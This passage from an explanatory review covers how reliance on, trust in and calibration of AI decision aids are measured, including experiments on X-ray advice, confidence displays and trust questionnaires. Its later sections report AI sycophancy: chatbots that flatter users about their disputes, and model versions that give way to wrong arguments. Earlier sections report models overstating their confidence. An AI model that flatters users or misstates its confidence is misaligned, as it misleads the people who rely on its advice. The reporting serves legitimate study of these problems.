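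Suppose 18 of the 30 disagreements involve sharp images, and the AI is right in 17 of them. The other 12 involve blurred images, and the doctor is right in 9 of them. An ideal decision-maker who could tell sharp from blurred, but had no other clue, would follow the AI on every sharp image and the doctor on every blurred one. That gives 86 right decisions (60 + 17 + 9), so the benchmark is 86% and the largest expected gain over the baseline is six points. The appropriate reliance level is 18 out of 30, or 60%.

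By this standard, Anna and Ben both under-rely slightly, because 57% is below 60%. This may seem odd for Ben, who accepted wrong advice 8 times out of 10. Guo and colleagues argue that the ordinary definitions cause the confusion. In many experiments, human-AI teams do better than the person alone but not the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. Yet the same teams lose most of their accuracy by accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. These conclusions conflict only if one word has to describe both how often people follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it.

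Dividing the loss into reliance loss and discrimination loss separates these. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI in exactly 17 disagreements would leave out one sharp image and expect an accuracy of about 85.1%. Both doctors have the same reliance loss, the 0.9 points between that figure and the benchmark. Their discrimination loss is the gap between 85.1% and their actual accuracy, about 2 points for Anna and 14 for Ben. The colleague who always complies loses six points, all of them reliance loss, because someone who follows every recommendation doesn't choose which ones to follow.

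To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. They also let each decision have its own payoff, so a hospital could treat a missed fracture as worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. Simple rates of over-reliance and under-reliance weight every mistake within a category equally.

The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's deception experiment, in which the AI was far more accurate than unaided people. They found that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy and those who saw words highlighted in the text had similar reliance losses, but those told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

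### Judging advice in hindsight

Even the ideal decision-maker in the fracture example makes four mistakes in the 30 disagreements, following the AI on the one sharp image that it got wrong and rejecting its advice on three blurred images that it got right. In hindsight, an evaluator would record one case of over-reliance and three of under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could have expected to do better. Relative AI reliance would be 85% and relative self-reliance 90%.

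The main objection to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right is that this faults people who sensibly followed good odds and lost, and rewards people who ignored good odds and were lucky. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with the distinction between "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice proved correct, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right beforehand. A strategy-graded measure can also distinguish between errors that look identical in hindsight. Following an AI that is slightly less likely to be right than you are is a small error, while following one that is much less likely to be right is a serious error.

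Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this point. They argue that people can learn to spot systematic errors but not random ones. Because most systems make some random errors, they regard 100% on both of their measures as a theoretical goal.

The objection is strongest when an evaluator judges a single decision or treats 100% as the target. It matters less when the evaluator compares two displays on the same cases, because bad luck should affect the users of both about equally. An evaluator can still conclude that Anna chooses better than Ben, even though some of their mistakes were unavoidable.

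Strategy-graded measures can also be hard to apply because they require an estimate of the odds. This is easy with two kinds of image but hard with hotel reviews, since no two are alike. Guo and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper limit for the benchmark. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and estimate who is more likely to be right in each group. For the upper limit, they treat the collected data as the whole truth. When every case is unique, this gives the ideal decision-maker the hindsight that Guo and colleagues object to. Their main results use the upper limit, but they checked that the lower one supported the same conclusions.

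### How asking for a first answer affects reliance

Schemmer's pair of measures, the dominance ratios and the framework of Guo and colleagues all compare the final decision with what the person would have decided alone. Researchers usually find this out by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Asking makes people think harder about the case and may also anchor them to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring could explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice.

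The same doubt applies to the six diagnostic studies, because every clinician recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The procedure may therefore have caused some of the stubbornness the researchers observed.

In one experiment, online workers predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. They followed the AI at a more suitable rate but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

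Schemmer and colleagues suggest that researchers could get around the problem by training a model on the answers people give without AI, then using it to predict what each person would have said without it. This would not change the task, but any error in the predicted answers would carry over into the measures of reliance. A hospital could instead choose a small random sample of cases and hide the AI's answer in those until the clinician commits to a diagnosis. It would still have to assume that the clinicians' unaided accuracy was the same in the other cases.

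### When the recorded outcome is a poor proxy

So far, the ground truth has been a fact that everyone accepts, but in practice organisations often score decisions against whatever outcome they record. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that this can make sound overrides look like mistakes, because the recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for what the decision-maker cares about.

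Risk tools used in courts often rate young defendants as high-risk because young people are more likely to be re-arrested. Judges sometimes override those scores because they consider young people less culpable. If the defendant is re-arrested, an evaluator who judges decisions by re-arrest would count the override as under-reliance. But the judge may have accepted the prediction and disagreed about how to treat the defendant.

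Another example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers in Pennsylvania decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have said they override it partly because they are concerned with whether the child is in danger now. A child could be in immediate danger without entering foster care, and an evaluator who checked only foster care records would count the social worker's judgment as an error.

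Past decisions distort the records in two further ways. If an investigation prevented abuse, the file shows a risky family with a good outcome, and a model trained on such files will underestimate the risk in similar families. A social worker who investigates despite the model's estimate may look under-reliant, even though investigating is what kept the earlier children safe. Some outcomes are also missing. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Guerdan and colleagues cite research in which human decisions predicted the recorded outcomes better once the analysis allowed for these gaps.

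Even a few wrong labels can change a comparison. Suppose the hospital had scored Anna and the AI against the original X-ray reports, and later CT scans showed that she was right in 3 of the 5 cases where she had rejected advice scored as correct. Her accuracy would rise from 83% to 86% and the AI's would fall from 80% to 77%, tripling her lead from 3 percentage points to 9.

Anyone who overrides a recommendation can claim afterwards to have been pursuing a better goal, and no records could prove them wrong. Guerdan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to find out whether people are rejecting the prediction or the outcome it is meant to represent. One check is to compare the organisation's preferred outcome with other evidence. In child protection, an evaluator might look at hospital admissions for injuries as well as foster placements. If the children whom social workers flagged against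 the tool's advice were rarely placed in foster care and also had few injuries, the case for the overrides would be much weaker. Without such checks, managers may press staff to follow a tool that is predicting the wrong thing.

A decision aid can also have benefits that measures of correctness don't capture. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) points out that clinical systems are supposed to save clinicians time and effort as well as improve accuracy. If Anna reached the same 83% in half the time, her reliance measures would not change.

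### Answers that people neither accept nor reject whole

All these measures assume that the AI gives one answer and the person either accepts or rejects it. People use chatbots differently. A doctor might ask one to compare two treatments, question part of its reply, ask for a revision and then copy two paragraphs into a letter. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that arise when researchers apply these measures to this kind of exchange.

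In a conversation with a chatbot, there may be no single moment of decision and no first answer that the AI hasn't influenced, because an early reply can shape how the person frames the whole problem. The chatbot's reply can also be partly right. If a doctor accepts its argument for one treatment but prescribes the other, it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. For some requests, such as advice about a relationship, there is no agreed correct answer.

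Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, by counting edits or comparing the meaning of the two versions sentence by sentence. This shows how much people adopt, but it has the same weakness as the agreement rate. A doctor who keeps 95% of an AI draft may have checked every line and found no problems, or may not have read it.

Another of their proposals is to judge reliance by what happens to the person. They define over-reliance as using the AI and failing to reach the desired outcome, and under-reliance as failing without the AI when using it would have led to success. These definitions work for tasks with no single right answer, but they bring back the problem of hindsight, since good career advice can still lead to a bad job. To identify under-reliance, an evaluator would also have to know whether the person would have succeeded with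 the AI's help. For advice about plans, the outcome might not appear for weeks.

Researchers can test reliance more directly by planting a false statement in an otherwise sound answer and seeing whether people catch it. This gives them a ground truth for at least that part of the text. They can also record whether people open the sources that the AI cites. Someone who corrects the planted error and keeps the rest is relying appropriately in the original sense, even though a log of accepted and rejected answers wouldn't show it. The method works only if the planted errors resemble the ones that the AI actually makes. A doctor who catches an obviously false date in a medical letter might still miss a plausible but wrong dose.

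## Calibration of AI confidence and of people's trust

A doctor who wants to reject an AI's mistakes and keep its right answers needs some way to tell them apart. One clue is the confidence level that many decision aids show with each recommendation, such as "fracture, 90%". The AI is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

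Researchers also call a doctor's trust calibrated if her confidence in the AI's advice matches how often that advice is right. Either the AI or the doctor can be calibrated without the other. If an AI displays 60% confidence on difficult X-rays and gets 60% of them right, it is calibrated, but a doctor who ignores the number and feels 90% sure of the advice trusts it too much. Another doctor might learn from experience that a badly calibrated AI is right only 70% of the time when it displays 90%, and so be 70% sure of that advice.

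Calibration also gives evaluators a target that trust questionnaires lack. If average trust rises from 3.5 to 4 on a five-point scale, evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether people now trust the AI too much. But if people estimate the chance that each recommendation is right, evaluators can compare those estimates with the share of recommendations that were right.

### Expected calibration error

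The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the recommendations into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose an AI reads 100 X-rays and gets 80 right:

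| Displayed confidence | X-rays | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | | 7.5 |

The expected calibration error is 7.5 percentage points, usually written as 0.075. Average confidence is 83.5%, only 3.5 points above accuracy, because the AI's underconfidence in the lowest bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the others. The formula for expected calibration error counts both kinds of error, so they don't cancel out. An evaluator can measure a doctor's calibration by putting the doctor's estimates in the first column.

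Suppose the AI instead displayed 80% on every X-ray and still got 80 right. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the doctor choose which advice to reject. If she had time to recheck half the X-rays, she would have to pick them at random and could expect them to include 10 of the 20 mistakes. The AI in the table is worse calibrated but more useful to her, because she could recheck the 50 X-rays displayed at 60% or 80%, which include 15 of the mistakes.

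The constant 80% lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AI in the table has an AUC of 0.66, and the constant one has an AUC of 0.5.

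### How well current models do

Language models have a similar problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that AUCs for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. That is well above chance, but a model that withheld its doubtful answers would still lose many correct ones. In the paper's example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers.

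Recent models are still overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, but on questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on text questions, overstated its accuracy on questions with images by 10 points, and the largest gap was almost 60 points.

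Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every model's confidence wouldn't calibrate it. The most accurate of the 15 models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated, so buyers can't rely on accuracy to find a well-calibrated model. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may not help much either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's.

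Calibration error was designed for classifiers, and it may miss problems in AI systems that do more than classify. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues this about agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help.

### What readers think a model knows

Good calibration doesn't help people who never see the model's confidence. Chatbot users usually see only text, so they must judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers measured each model's own confidence from its internal probabilities,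 which participants did not see.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Participants were also overconfident in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29 whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

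The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. It may have been reasonable for participants to expect a chatbot to do better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

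In a second round, the researchers varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. Participants had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

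Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two corresponded. Participants' confidence in the chatbot's answers became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers became no more accurate. Few participants had specialist knowledge, and learning that answer B is probably wrong doesn't reveal whether the right answer is A, C or D. When participants rejected the chatbot's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, a warning might still be useful, because people could look up the answer or ask an expert.

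Explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose, but their accuracy went from 49.8% with the AI's answer alone to 48.8%.

### Displaying confidence or accuracy

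A more direct approach is to show people how likely the AI is to be right. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict from census records whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar cases.

Showing participants the AI's confidence made their reliance on the AI better calibrated. They adopted its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction, whereas participants who weren't shown the confidence adopted the answer about equally often at every level. But showing it did not detectably change the accuracy of their final decisions.

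The researchers attributed the lack of improvement to people and the AI finding the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When it was unsure, people were even less accurate than the AI, so relying on their own judgment didn't help. Confidence scores should be more useful when people and the AI are good at different cases. If doctors were better than the AI at reading blurred X-rays, a confidence score that fell on those images could tell them when to use their own judgment. The experiment had only 36 participants in each half, so Zhang and colleagues could also have missed a modest improvement.

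Some organisations instead tell users how accurate the AI is overall. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people who each decided ten loan applications. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, a second was also told that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third saw this figure with a comparison, such as "about as reliable as the five-day weather prediction".

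The stated accuracy had no detectable effect on self-reported trust, reliance or the accuracy of decisions. The first group made the right decision 54% of the time and the second 55%. The comparisons didn't change trust or reliance either, but the group that saw them made the right decision only 48% of the time. One comparison was with the punctuality of French trains, which some participants knew nothing about. Another was with weather forecasts, and one participant thought less of the AI because forecasts were so often wrong.

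All three groups would have done better by following every recommendation, since the AI was right on seven of the ten applications. He and colleagues suspected that participants overestimated their own ability, but did not measure this directly. Consistent with their suspicion, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that the more confident people were before they saw the AI's answer, the less likely they were to adopt it when it differed from their own.

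Higher accuracy figures may have more effect. In an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, participants predicted whether people would want to see their dates again. Telling them that the AI was 60% or 70% accurate didn't change how often they agreed with it, but a figure of 90% or 95% raised agreement from about 75% to 80%. The effect disappeared once participants saw how accurate the AI had been on their own cases. An overall figure is the same for every recommendation, so, like an AI that always displays 80%, it can change how much advice people follow but can't help them identify which advice to reject.

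### When overstated confidence helps

If people underuse good advice, exaggerating the AI's confidence might improve their decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, identifying cities, detecting sarcasm and estimating incomes. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, as a stand-in for an AI. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.074.

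People revised their first answer in only about half of cases. The researchers trained a model to predict these revisions, then used it to find the change in displayed confidence that would make final answers most accurate. They adjusted the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

With α and β both set to 1, a confidence of 70% appears as 86% and 90% appears as 96%, but the recommended answer stays the same. The settings that worked best for the participants exaggerated the AI's confidence.

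They then recruited 50 people for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, and exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

Like other ways of raising compliance, exaggeration works best when the AI is more accurate than its users and they follow it too little. In the earlier data on paintings, people were right 64% of the time alone and 76% with the original advice, but the AI was right 90% of the time. They could have gained another 14 or 15 points by following it every time. For sarcasm, people finished only two points below the AI, so more compliance could have helped them little. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit of exaggeration shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7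 as the AI's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did not recommend using their method in practice, and acknowledged that it could mislead users. They did not test it on experts or study the effects of long use. A doctor who discovered that the AI was right only 80% of the time when it displayed 95% confidence might reasonably start to ignore the displayed confidence.

### When calibrated confidence is not enough

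Calibrated confidence can also fail people who use it sensibly, because it is correct only on average. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that even with a perfectly calibrated AI, a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions. Here, "rational" means that a doctor who would diagnose a fracture at given levels of her own confidence and the AI's would also do so if either were higher.

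Suppose an AI gives 100 X-rays a 20% chance of showing a fracture and another 100 a 40% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, because 20 of the first hundred and 40 of the second hundred do show one. The doctor, who has also examined the patients, suspects a fracture in half of all the cases:

| | AI gives a 20% chance | AI gives a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects a fracture | 16 of 20 have one (80%) | 36 of 80 have one (45%) |
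| Doctor does not | 4 of 80 have one (5%) | 4 of 20 have one (20%) |

The pattern could arise if a harmless shadow on some X-rays raises both the AI's estimate and the doctor's suspicion. When the AI's estimate is 40%, her suspicion often comes from the same shadow, but when the estimate is 20%, it comes from something the AI has no data on, such as how the patient walks.

She would be right most often, in 152 of the 200 cases (76%), if she diagnosed a fracture when she suspected one and the AI gave 20%, but not when she suspected one and it gave 40%. Following that rule would mean treating a higher estimate from the AI as a reason not to diagnose a fracture, which no sensible user would do without seeing this table. The best rule that meets the definition of rationality is to diagnose a fracture whenever she suspects one, which would make her right in 72% of cases.

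Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose "human-alignment" as a remedy. It requires that if the person's confidence and the AI's are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first group. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would ask for the doctor's opinion first. If she suspected a fracture, it would display 80% instead of 20%, and 45% instead of 40%. She could then diagnose a fracture whenever the AI displayed more than 50%, and be right 76% of the time.

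They looked for supporting evidence in data on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. The Cities task had the fewest violations of alignment and was the only one on which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. That fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many other ways.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a controlled test in which 703 people played a card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. Three groups used the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with people's own by changing which cards each group saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned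 groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

But the groups also saw different cards, so alignment was not the only difference between them. A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison, because it saw the same selection of cards as the worst-aligned group but with the AI's confidence adjusted to improve alignment. The adjustment raised the rate of best guesses by only about two points, but it removed only part of the misalignment, so a better method might help more.

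Alignment matters most when people know things the AI doesn't, because they should then sometimes overrule it. The method also needs data on how confident people were in many past cases, and a way to get their opinion before they see the AI's. If users have little to add and follow the AI's advice too rarely, as in the paintings task, they need a reason to comply more often, and better alignment may not give them one.

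### Understated confidence as a teaching aid

People also need to judge their own answers well, and an AI that understates its confidence may help them do so. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. At first, nearly half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, though they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. They then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, many close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's classifications.

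When participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

The experiment didn't test whether these people then made better use of AI advice. But the paper cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence. This made calibration worse for the majority, who were already overconfident. A display that exaggerates the AI's confidence might therefore improve people's immediate decisions while making them worse at recognising when they need help.

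## Surveys of trust and satisfaction

Most trust surveys ask users how strongly they agree with general statements about a system, not how likely each recommendation is to be right. Researchers then average the answers. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires.

### What the questionnaires ask

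The most popular questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. Users rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers about distrust, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 answers. This average can hide strong, conflicting views. Suppose a doctor gives the trust statements 6 because the software is usually excellent, and the distrust statements 6 because it once missed a child's fracture without warning. She scores 4.3. A colleague with no strong views, who gives the trust statements 4 and the distrust statements 3, scores 4.4.

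Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust belong in one score. They showed 1,485 people a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one working well and the other failing. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score, although even the two-score version missed one of the researchers' thresholds for a good fit. They recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, but by one count only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust at all.

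The questionnaire has other weaknesses. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires used in research on people and robots, noted that Jian and colleagues did not define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. One of the seven trust statements is "I am familiar with the system". If a user's answer to it rises from 2 to 7 after six months, her trust score rises by 0.7 points, even if her opinion of the system hasn't changed.

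Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original version of the survey is skewed towards positive ratings. A score of 5 out of 7 may therefore mean little on its own. Comparing two systems on the same questionnaire is safer, since the skew should affect both.

A newer questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, separates two reasons for trusting something. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) presents it as a tool designed for robots but intended to work for trust between people too. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), eight of its 16 items cover performance trust, with words such as "reliable", "predictable" and "skilled". The other eight cover moral trust, with words such as "sincere", "candid" and "principled". A radiologist who thought an AI was very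 skilled but suspected the manufacturer of tuning it to recommend extra scans would give it a high performance score and a low moral one.

Many experiments instead ask a single question, such as how much the participant agrees with "I trust this AI". Either version measures trust in the system as a whole, so it can't show which recommendations the person would follow.

### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

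A junior doctor who has 30 X-rays waiting and has seen few wrist fractures might rate her trust in the AI software at 2 out of 7 but accept every recommendation, because she has no time to check them and trusts her own judgment even less. Her senior colleague might rate his trust at 6 but often override the software, because he has read thousands of wrist X-rays and is confident in his own judgment. He would score higher than her on a survey of trust but lower on compliance.

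Both doctors fit the account in *Trust in automation*, in which workload and self-confidence affect reliance separately from trust. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about AI, that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust. They add that people may also trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice.

Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, though it can make reliance more likely. Gutzwiller and colleagues observed that trust may not perfectly predict whether people rely on a technology, yet designers routinely use it as a goal.

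### When people trust the less useful display

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ratings predict how well people decide. Participants judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time.

The 65 participants in the main group saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the experiment. "Inductive" explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar. "Deductive" explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with the photographs), and 63% preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with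 63% with the photographs.

A hospital that chose its display by survey would have picked the one that made errors harder to catch, though it would have lost little in overall accuracy. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with the lists (81%) and the photographs (78%), and the researchers found no significant difference overall. In a simpler comparison, higher trust did go with higher accuracy. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its answers, and they were more accurate (74% against 68%).

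The ratings also depended on how the researchers asked for them. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of making their own judgment about the meal. These participants trusted the version with photographs more, the reverse of the main result. When 11 people made the original judgments while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. They recommended using ratings alongside measures of performance.

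The following year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they saw the AI's advice. In one, participants answered first and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the recommendation and its explanation straight away, or worked without AI.

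The 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI was again right 75% of the time. When it named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three designs. The share who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% achieved on the same questions by people working without AI. Across all questions, the designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

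The evidence is mixed for Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants found the three designs more complex, but their average trust was only slightly lower (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5), as was their wish to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Participants who trusted or liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Those with higher trust were more likely to follow wrong advice about which ingredient to remove, but no more likely to follow right advice. This correlation doesn't establish that trust caused the errors, since people who knew little about food might have both trusted the AI more and failed to notice its mistakes. Still, an evaluator who saw only the high trust scores would have taken them as a good sign.

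Satisfaction ratings were more informative about whether to have an AI at all. People were least satisfied and least accurate when they worked without one. But in both this experiment and the earlier one, ratings were a poor guide to which form of help would let people catch mistakes.

### Flattering advice

The gap between ratings and quality may be wider when the advice concerns the user's own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their October 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The journal version, published under the same title in *Science* in March 2026, added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

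In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is in the wrong. Each participant imagined being the person the forum had sided against, then read a reply that either defended that person or agreed with the forum. The flattering replies were real output from a version of GPT-4o that predated the update OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery.

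In another experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering advice about 9% higher in quality. They also reported 6–8% more performance trust and 6–9% more moral trust, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. Across all three experiments, the increase in rated quality ranged from 9% to 15%.

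Yet the flattering advice made people more certain that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. It also made them less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice.

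The imagined disputes are the better test of whether people preferred worse advice, because Reddit users had independently judged who was wrong. Others may not share those users' standards, but the researchers found similar results when they used other judges as the baseline. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. The critical chatbot disapproved of the user's actions whatever they were, so some participants may have been right to reject its view and rate it poorly.

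The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, the difference in ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. Either explanation poses the same problem for an evaluator, since good advice sometimes has to be critical.

The third experiment gives direct evidence that advice can influence people who trust it less. Participants read the same replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who thought the reply came from an AI rated its quality lower and trusted it less, by about one point on the moral scale. But the label did not detectably change how much the flattering replies affected participants' view of the dispute or their willingness to make amends.

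Open comments might not have exposed the problem either. Participants who used the flattering chatbot called it "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who used the critical one. Recognising flattery may not be enough to correct the ratings. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flattery from computers raised people's evaluations even when they knew it was insincere.

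### An accurate but less popular chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ratings of four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with their accuracy. They gave each version different instructions:

- The objective version had to put accuracy before agreement and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it.
- The baseline had no special instructions.
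- The soft-sycophantic version had to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic version had to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy, and give way whenever challenged.

On ordinary test questions, all four versions were about equally accurate, at 53–54%. The researchers then used a different set of questions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic version with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic version with 8.7%.

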